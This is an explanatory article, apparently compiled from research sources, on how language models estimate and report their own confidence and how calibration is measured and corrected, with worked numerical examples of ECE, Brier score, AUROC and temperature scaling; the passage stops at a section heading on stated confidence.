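# Calibration and self-estimated accuracy in language models

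## What a model can be asked to estimate about itself

A language model that answers a question can also give a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence, for how likely the answer is to be right. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 are correct. Self-estimates of this kind predate language models and are not limited to them. In May 2023, researchers at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley announced a set of algorithms that output explanations of data and estimate how good those explanations are. MIT News' *Probabilistic AI that knows how well it's working* described this ability as unique among AI tools, a strong claim that depends on what "quality" means. The researchers measured quality against an idealized Bayesian reasoner, which weighs every available explanation exactly as the rules of probability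 require.

The algorithms were probabilistic programs (computer programs that may make random choices), not language models. In *SMCP3*, the paper behind the announcement, Lew, Matheos and colleagues (2023) applied the method to tracking objects in three dimensions, modelling systems that change over time and clustering data. Researchers have not agreed on whether a language model can do the same for its own explanations. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) describes language models as unreliable at evaluating their own outputs, but reports that a small added mechanism called Gnosis can predict a model's failures from signals inside the network.

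The Berkeley side of the collaboration wanted such estimates for a practical reason. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of *SMCP3*, an AI system that is unsure what a person wants should act cautiously and perhaps ask, which it can only do if it has a usable measure of its own uncertainty. George Matheos, one of the paper's two lead authors, made two separate complaints to MIT News about many newer algorithms, which output a single idea of what is going on. They leave it unclear whether other explanations are plausible, and whether the one given is any good.

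### How a language model produces probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If "all" comes next, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text and gives 0.77 to "the". The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole answer is likewise the product of its tokens' probabilities. It measures how likely those words are to come next, not how likely the answer is to be true. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president, but the probability is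 split between them because they are different strings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out this ambiguity.

To write text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get different answers. About one run in three will continue with "the" instead of "all", and everything after that may differ. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Course slides from the University of Washington give the rule, which divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.44 for "all" would rise to about 0.58, and at 2 it would fall to about 0.35. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the output often still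 varies between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the server's load varied. A busier server groups requests differently, which changes the order of additions in the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, sometimes enough to change which token is most probable.

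The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed the network billions of tokens of text and have it predict each one from the ones before it. After each prediction, they adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a parlour game in which a player guesses a passage word by word and hears the right word after each mistake. The network learns that the square root of 4 is 2 because knowing this helps it predict the text. It may also learn that "The professor said that" tends to continue with "he", since training does not distinguish facts from writers' habits.

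Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after the model has learned to follow instructions from examples. It adjusts the weights so that responses that receive high rewards become more probable. Some rewards come from preferences, where people or another model compare two responses and mark the better one. The preferred response may still be false. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup opens with "I don't really know" and then asserts that Americans call all processed foods in bottles smoothies. Other rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. If the reward depends only on that number, a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, however certain the model was. According to MIT News, conversational systems often misjudge their own uncertainty after this kind of training.

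### Five estimates about one guess

Suppose a person has a rule about triples of numbers in mind and tells a model that 2-4-6, 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 fit it and 6-4-2 does not. The model proposes "even numbers rising by two". This puzzle is a variant of one that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to 29 people in 1960. He gave them only 2-4-6 and told them whether each further triple they proposed fit his rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only 6 of the 29 got the rule right at their first announcement, though 21 eventually did.

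One can ask a model for the probability that its answer is correct. Correctness here depends on a fact outside the model. If the model answers "even numbers rising by two", it is correct only if that is the rule the person had in mind. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(True). They had a model propose an answer, showed the answer back to it and measured the probability it assigned to "True". These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, although models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were correct. Showing the model several of its other attempts first improved the estimates.

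Before the person has shown any triples, one can ask the model how likely it is to solve a puzzle of this kind. This is an estimate of the model's ability, not of whether a particular answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues call their version P(IK), for "I know", and score it against the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. They acknowledge that a model might simply learn which questions are hard for everyone. But when they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that at least part of the estimate is about the model itself.

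A model's advance estimate of its success on number puzzles can be compared with measured success rates. Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games per model with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. Qwen3-8B, a small model answering without intermediate reasoning, found the rule in 6% of games and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%, so calibrated estimates would have been near 0.06 and 0.73. Models seem to be poor at predicting their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked a range of models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most could still distinguish the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail better than chance. This ability is known as discrimination, and a model can have it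 even when all its estimates are too high. Starting a task did not reliably improve the estimates. On longer tasks, where the researchers asked again after each step, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Whether the proposed rule fits the data is a narrower question, and answering it doesn't require trusting the model's own estimate. "Even numbers rising by two" gives the right label to all four triples. Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model translate each guessed rule into a short Python function, which they could then run on any triple. Fit is easy to check when a rule is this precise, but it is weak evidence that the rule is correct, because "any three increasing numbers" and "2-4-6, 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and nothing else" also fit all four labels.

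### Bayes' rule, rival rules and missing rules

To ask whether the rule beats its rivals, one needs a way to compare rules that all fit. Bayes' rule supplies it. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. For a hypothesis h and data D:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(h | D), is the posterior. The denominator P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add to 1. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) calls P(D) the marginal likelihood.

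This example uses three candidate rules with the invented priors below and assumes that the person mislabels one triple in twenty. All three rules predict all four labels, so each has the same likelihood, 0.95⁴. The posteriors therefore equal the priors, and the model has learned nothing about which rule is right. The model then tests 3-5-7, and the person answers that it fits. The first rule predicted that it wouldn't, so its weight is multiplied by 0.05, the chance that the person slipped, while the weights of the other two are multiplied by 0.95.

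| Candidate rule | Prior | After four labels | After "3-5-7 fits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Any numbers rising by two | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Any increasing numbers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

"Any numbers rising by two" is now more probable than either rival, but it still has a 43% chance of being wrong. Even in this small calculation, estimating which hypothesis is most likely is different from estimating how likely it is to be correct.

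The remaining estimate is the probability that the search did not miss a better rule. Suppose the model had never thought of Wason's rule, "any increasing numbers". If it considers only the first two rules, with their priors scaled up to add to 1, the same five labels give "any numbers rising by two" a posterior of 0.92 instead of 0.57. If the person was using Wason's rule, the model is now very confident in the wrong rule. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a rule is missing.

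More data may not expose the gap, because the model may choose tests that cannot. If its rule is narrower than the true one, every triple that fits its rule also fits the true rule and gets a yes. A model whose rule is "even numbers rising by two" could keep testing triples like 10-12-14 and 30-32-34 without finding the error. Only a triple that breaks its rule, such as 1-2-9, could show that the rule is too narrow. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests for this problem with 100 games that use words instead of numbers. For example, the player might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal". The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category within 20 turns in 75% of games. Models that mostly proposed examples fitting their current guess did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the share of such tests and success.

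The games were designed so that tests outside the guess would usually be the useful ones, which matters when interpreting the correlation. When a guess is too broad, testing inside it works well, as the psychologists Klayman and Ha showed in 1987. The habit of testing inside the guess also seems partly correctable. Jhaveri and colleagues, who saw the same pattern with number triples, raised the average rate of discovery from 42% to 56% with prompts that pushed models to consider opposites or counterexamples. Better searching makes a missed rule less likely, but it doesn't give the user an estimate of the remaining chance of missing one.

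A model can also explain how it arrived at its rule, but none of the five estimates shows whether that explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the answer. A model could be right in exactly 80% of the cases where it gives 0.8 and still invent its explanation in every one of them. Kadavath and colleagues list calibration, self-knowledge and explainability as separate parts of honesty, which allows for a system to have one without the others. The number games provide a little evidence about faithfulness, since Jhaveri and colleagues checked that the rule a model announces generally reflects its current hypothesis. That check is much stronger evidence about which rule the model is using than about how it arrived at that rule.

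## Measuring calibration

A single answer can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 was appropriate, since one such answer in five should be wrong. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct answer and P̂ the confidence. Of all the answers with confidence p, a share p must be correct. No test can confirm this exactly, because it would need many answers at every possible value of p. Researchers rely on summaries instead, and each summary leaves something out.

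Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of its answers, and 45 of those are correct. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and 24 of those are correct. Its overall accuracy is 0.69.

### Gaps between confidence and accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model's points all fall on the diagonal. In the example, the answers at 0.6 confidence fall on the diagonal because 24 of the 40 are correct. The answers at 0.9 fall below it, at 0.75, so the model is overconfident there. When confidence takes many different values, researchers first sort the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot each bin's average confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

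Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and takes the bin sizes into account:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between accuracy and average confidence in any bin, or 0.15 in the example.

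ECE has no sign, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of recent language models, adds a signed gap, the average confidence minus the accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident overall. In the example, the gap is 0.78 − 0.69 = +0.09. This equals the ECE only because neither group is underconfident. If 33 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been correct instead of 24, the signed gap would be 0 and the ECE would be 0.18.

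### Scoring each answer

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't require bins. At 0.9 confidence, a correct answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. At 0.6, they score 0.16 and 0.36. The model's score is therefore (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.222.

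The square matters because it makes the score proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes q and reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so any other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when only the honest report gets the best expected score, as it does here. They also warn against improper scores that look sensible. The plain distance |p − y| is one such score. The model's average distance is 0.372, and it could lower this to 0.31 by claiming certainty about all 100 answers, including the 31 wrong ones.

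The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It gives a penalty of −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Pretraining minimises the same quantity for a language model's next-token predictions. If a forecaster believes q but reports p, its expected penalty rises by the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The example's logarithmic score is 0.662.

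The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. At a confidence of 1, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The infinite penalty is a problem for scoring confidence that a model writes out, because models do claim certainty about wrong answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Capping confidence at 0.999 would keep the logarithmic score finite, but the result would depend heavily on the cap.

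### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which matters to a user deciding which answers to check. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

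The example has 69 correct and 31 wrong answers, which make 2,139 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs and the lower in 24 × 15 = 360. The other 1,059, almost half, are ties because the model uses just two confidence values. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, which is only slightly better than guessing.

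AUROC depends only on order. If the model divided every confidence by ten, its AUROC would not change, although its calibration would be terrible.

The risk-coverage curve shows how much discrimination helps someone who can leave questions unanswered. It plots the error rate (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage), adding answers from most to least confident. The example model's error rate is 25% if it keeps only its 60 answers at 0.9 and 31% if it answers everything. Where to stop depends on how much worse an error is than an unanswered question. The model's risk averaged over all levels of coverage, with ties in random order, is 0.264. It would be 0.054 with an ideal ordering of the same answers and 0.31 with a random one. *Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) plots accuracy instead of error, which makes a larger area under the curve better, so readers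 need to check the direction before comparing published figures.

Becker and Soatto's results also show that methods with the same ECE can differ in discrimination. They measured GPT-4-turbo's confidence in several ways on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Asking the model for a number and reading the probabilities of its answer tokens both gave an average ECE of 0.144, but the average AUROC was 0.671 for the stated numbers and 0.797 for the token probabilities. The token probabilities were much better at picking out errors, which a comparison by ECE alone would have missed. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports measures of both calibration and discrimination because accuracy and calibration alone can mislead when most answers are correct or most are wrong.

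### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination at once. Take a group of answers that share the confidence p and have accuracy a. By the same algebra as in the proof above, their average Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The second part is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Statisticians can then use the law of total variance, which splits the variance of all outcomes into the variance within groups and the variance between their averages. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out this derivation and credits the split to work by Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1973. With ā for the overall accuracy, it is

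Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the average of (p − a)², resolution is the average of (a − ā)² and uncertainty is ā(1 − ā). The names are a little treacherous, since a high "reliability" means bad calibration. Resolution is high when the groups differ in accuracy, which is what makes confidence informative.

In the example, reliability is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. Resolution is small, at 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, because the groups' accuracies of 0.75 and 0.60 are close to the overall accuracy of 0.69. Uncertainty is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Together they give 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.2220.

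If the model gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.69 every time, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score would improve to 0.2139, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the errors. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same situation in weather forecasting. A forecast taken from the historical average is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are too spread out to be very useful. With co-authors, they propose the principle of making a forecast as sharp as possible while keeping it calibrated.

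A better remedy keeps the two groups and relabels 0.9 as 0.75. Reliability then falls to zero, resolution is unchanged, and the Brier score drops to 0.2085.

| Measure | Original | Always 0.69 | 0.9 relabelled as 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2220 | 0.2139 | 0.2085 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.607 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Error rate on the most confident 60 | 25% | 31% | 25% |

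The logarithmic score ranks the three in the same order. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same kinds of terms. The original model's logarithmic score splits into 0.055 − 0.012 + 0.619.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, since otherwise a constant forecast at the average rate would score better. The original model fails this test, and so does a forecaster that Siegert constructed. This forecaster gives the exact probability of an event in five cases out of six, but gives 1 in the sixth, where the true probability is 0.55. That exaggeration adds 0.034 to the score, while the correct variation in the other forecasts lowers it by only 0.029. Still, "useless" is a harsh word for this forecaster,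 because it ranks the cases perfectly and someone who knew about the exaggeration could correct it by changing one number.

The constant forecaster also has the advantage of using an accuracy, 0.69, that nobody knew until the answers were marked, and its lead may be luck. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) computes the standard error of a Brier score by dividing the standard deviation of the individual answers' scores by the square root of the number of answers. By this method, the difference between the original model and the constant forecaster is 0.008 with a standard error of 0.015, so a hundred answers are far too few to show which is better.

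Comparing scores between models can also be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Two language models that answer the same questions don't meet this condition, because each forecasts whether its own answers are correct. The Brier score's uncertainty term is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time, so the second can have a much better score without being better at predicting its errors. Researchers sometimes adjust for this by dividing by the score of a constant forecast, but Gneiting and Raftery note that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

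### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If one bin contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors cancel. In the variant of the example where 33 of the 40 less confident answers are correct, separate bins give an ECE of 0.18 and a single wide bin gives 0. Splitting a bin never lowers the ECE, so finer bins tend to make a model look worse.

Dai and Wang measured how much the choice of bins affects ECE for GPT-5.2 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 bins containing equal numbers of answers, it was 0.051. All four calculations used the same answers and confidences, so the binning method alone could double the reported error. Dai and Wang attribute the instability to the model's tendency to give a few round numbers, which leaves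 most bins nearly empty and places a large share of the answers near a bin boundary. They also compared different confidence scales, whose ranking was the same with 10, 15 and 20 bins. An ECE is therefore more trustworthy for comparing conditions under a fixed set of bins than as an absolute figure.

Small bins also create errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8. Often 7 or 9 will be correct instead of 8, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers it is about 0.01. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero. *Calibration without Ground Truth* resamples the answers many times to see how the result varies, which measures the noise in an ECE but doesn't remove this upward bias.

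No choice of bins solves the problem completely, because wide bins hide calibration errors and narrow bins produce false ones. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) examines the version of ECE that squares the gaps. No method is guaranteed to approach the true value of this measure, even with unlimited data, without assumptions about how accuracy changes with confidence. The binned estimate does approach the calibration error of the binned confidences, provided that the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

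Researchers have several ways to reduce the problems caused by the choice of bins. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, puts equal numbers of answers in each bin so that none is nearly empty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a procedure called ECESweep, which adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. The idea is that a drop in accuracy from one bin to the next probably reflects noise, although a model could really be less accurate when it is more confident. *ConfidenceBench* also reports a smoothed version of the measure, which averages over neighbouring confidences and so needs no bin boundaries. The Brier score doesn't need bins either, unless researchers split it into its three parts, which requires grouping the answers.

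High accuracy can make a low ECE almost meaningless. A model that is right 97% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) mentions this weakness but still reports ECE for comparison with earlier work. The problem will become more common as models improve and score close to 100% on more tests.

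### Different subjects and different questions

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 answers, 50 about history and 50 about chemistry. It gets 48 right in history and 32 in chemistry. Since 80 of the 100 are correct, its ECE is 0. Yet it is underconfident by 0.16 in history and overconfident by 0.16 in chemistry, so a chemist who relies on the 0.8 will find nearly twice as many errors as expected.

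Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and mostly underconfident on science trivia. To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers also asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They used United States life tables to find the actual probability for each guess. For the 1-year range, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the actual figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average estimate was 80.5% and the actual figure was 92.0%.

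Averages can almost entirely hide overconfidence that grows with question difficulty. GPT-o3 also showed this pattern on the life-expectancy questions, yet its mean confidence was 54.1% and its mean score was 54.2%. Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy that changes too little as questions get harder, as it does in people.

Evaluators can check calibration within each subject, then within each topic, and so on, but only up to a point. A single answer is either right or wrong, so in a group of one, only a confidence of 1 or 0 can match the outcome. Calibration always depends on how answers are grouped, and a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without specifying the grouping. Smaller groups also make measured accuracy less reliable because they contain fewer answers. A sensible compromise is to check calibration on the kinds of questions people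 will actually use the model for.

A change in the questions can worsen calibration even if the model stays the same. If nine users in ten start asking the model above about chemistry, its accuracy at 0.8 confidence falls to 0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.64, or 0.67, even though no individual question has become harder. Entirely new kinds of questions can do more harm. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison which found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate as test data differ more from the training data.

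Becker and Soatto treat this as a reason to distrust ECE altogether. They argue that it mixes uncertainty about an answer with uncertainty about whether future questions will resemble the test questions, and that nobody can quantify the second while the model is in use. They are right about the moment of use, since a good ECE on last year's questions doesn't guarantee a good one on today's. But the argument also applies to AUROC, which they prefer. Correct and wrong answers are easier to separate on a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions, so AUROC may fall when all the questions are similarly difficult. Marking a sample of the new answers also allows a partial check, after the fact, of whether ECE is still good.

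### When someone has to judge what is correct

To use any of these measures, a researcher must know whether each answer is right or wrong. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, and much of the evidence comes from them. Becker and Soatto used only multiple-choice questions and left open-ended answers to future work. Dai and Wang used two multiple-choice sets and a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers.

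Even with simple formats, researchers must decide which replies to count. Michael and colleagues excluded replies they could not parse and 54 in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in usable form, which reduced the logic set from 230 questions to 86. Models may well have hedged when they were least sure, so excluding those replies could affect what the study is trying to measure, though 54 is a small number here.

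Confidence in a long answer can refer to each claim or to the answer as a whole. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true independently of the others. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A model could report either number and be calibrated, as long as the grading uses the same definition. If the model reports 0.95 and the grader marks the whole answer wrong for one false claim, the model will look badly overconfident. The Brier score can also handle partial credit. If the outcome is the share of claims that are true, the best report is the expected share. *Walking Through Uncertainty* compares confidence with an estimate of how often the model gets a question right. This measures how closely confidence matches the model's ability on the question, but is less informative about whether one particular answer is correct.

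Free text also needs a grader, and for thousands of answers this is often another language model. Its mistakes enter the calibration measure. Suppose the grader mislabels one answer in ten, whatever the confidence. Of the answers to which a perfectly calibrated model gives 0.9, the grader will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% as correct. The model will appear overconfident by 0.08, and more answers won't make the error go away. If people mark a random sample and find that the grader's error rate is e, researchers can correct the measured accuracy m:

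true accuracy = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

With m = 0.82 and e = 0.1, the formula gives back 0.9. It assumes that the grader is equally likely to err on right and wrong answers at every level of confidence. A grader trained on similar text may make the same mistakes as the model, and will then tend to mark the model's confident errors as correct. This makes overconfidence look smaller than it is, and only grading from an independent source can reveal its true size.

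### Temperature scaling

If a model's confidence is consistently too high, an engineer can correct it after training without changing the network's weights. The simplest widely used method is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores for the possible answers by a temperature T, as in sampling, but does so to make the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. The engineer picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on questions that have known answers and were not used in training. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

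Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and document classifiers. One was a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Fitting T on 5,000 held-out images reduced its ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. They argue that the network was originally overconfident because, even after it had learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly, it could still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers for this task, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it fitted the peculiarities of the held-out images. Adjusting T alone was enough because the network's overconfidence was similar across its predictions.

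In the 100-answer example, no single temperature T corrects both groups of answers. Suppose each question has two options. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. That matches the first group's accuracy, but the same T lowers the second group's confidence from 0.6, which was already calibrated, to 0.55. The ECE still falls from 0.09 to 0.02, and the Brier score falls from 0.2220 to 0.2095, close to the 0.2085 that relabelling achieved. Relabelling each bin with its measured accuracy is itself a repair method, called histogram binning. It can correct each group separately but needs enough held-out answers in every bin. On the photographs, it reached an ECE of 2.66%, worse than temperature scaling.

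Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's answers or its accuracy, because dividing all the scores for a question by the same number doesn't change which is highest. It can't fix the history and chemistry case, where both subjects have a confidence of 0.8 but need corrections in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out questions come from the same distribution as the later ones, so a shift in the questions can make the model miscalibrated again.

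Temperature scaling also doesn't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With two options per question, a single temperature keeps all the confidences in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58 in the example. With three or more options, the order can change a little. At T = 2, a question with probabilities of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18 has a top confidence of 0.485, below the 0.505 of a question that started at 0.51, 0.49 and 0. Such swaps depend on how the probability is spread over the other options, and fitting T doesn't optimize the order. When a model states its confidence as a single number, any correction that keeps higher numbers above lower ones leaves AUROC unchanged. Becker and Soatto measured an AUROC of 0.671 for GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence and 0.797 for its token probabilities. No such correction could close that gap, which requires a different way of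 obtaining the confidence.

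## Reading confidence from a language model

How well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones depends largely on its source. Researchers use five main sources, which differ in how much computation and how much access to the model they require. That access is not always available. Michael and colleagues got no usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or GPT-o3, and only the five most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4o.

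| Source of confidence | What the user needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a second response |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more responses, sometimes 100 |
| Probe | Internal activations and, usually, marked answers for training | Almost none after training |

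### The probability of the answer tokens

For a question with lettered options, the software reads the probability of each letter and rescales these probabilities to add to 1. The chosen letter's share is the confidence. For free text, the most obvious measure is the product of the token probabilities, which falls with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a 50-token answer gets 0.36 and a 200-token answer gets 0.02. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, therefore consider the raw product unsuitable for long reasoning.

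Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the effect of length, but a single doubtful token barely lowers the mean because most tokens in a derivation are easy to predict. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that decides the answer has 0.10, the mean is 0.979, compared with 0.990 if all 200 had a probability of 0.99.

Using only the probabilities of the final answer's tokens avoids the filler, but this fails when the model writes out its reasoning first. If the reasoning has already concluded that the answer is C, a high probability for "C" mostly shows that the model will repeat that conclusion. Michael and colleagues moved their planned full comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence to an appendix because of this problem. In the three models they could compare, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, stated confidence was usually slightly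 better calibrated.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

The P(True) method comes from the 2022 experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (weights) and had mostly gone through only pretraining, so the results come from a different kind of system than today's assistants. They first tested multiple-choice questions. When the options were labeled with letters, the model's probabilities were well calibrated across a large collection of tests, including a logic test that was hard for it. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

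Replacing the last option in each question with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because the model chose that option too rarely. Giving the model 20 solved examples didn't help. Comparing listed options is evidently easier for the model than judging whether any of them is right.

The P(True) method prompts the model directly to judge whether its answer is true. A second prompt repeats the question and the model's answer with the options (A) True and (B) False, and the software reads the probability of "(A)". This takes one more pass through the network and one token of output. A user who sees only text could estimate the probability by repeating the prompt and counting how often the model replies "(A)", but this takes more computation.

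The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on proposed answers written by people, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. One likely reason is that a model tends to generate answers it finds plausible. Without examples, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples from the same task it was reasonably calibrated, although the examples improved the overall level of the estimates more than their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Models of every size were better at sorting answers into right and wrong when the answers came from smaller models. Showing the model its other attempts before it judged an answer helped less with code and worked mathematics than with short answers.

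Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. It looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't correct.

### Stated confidence

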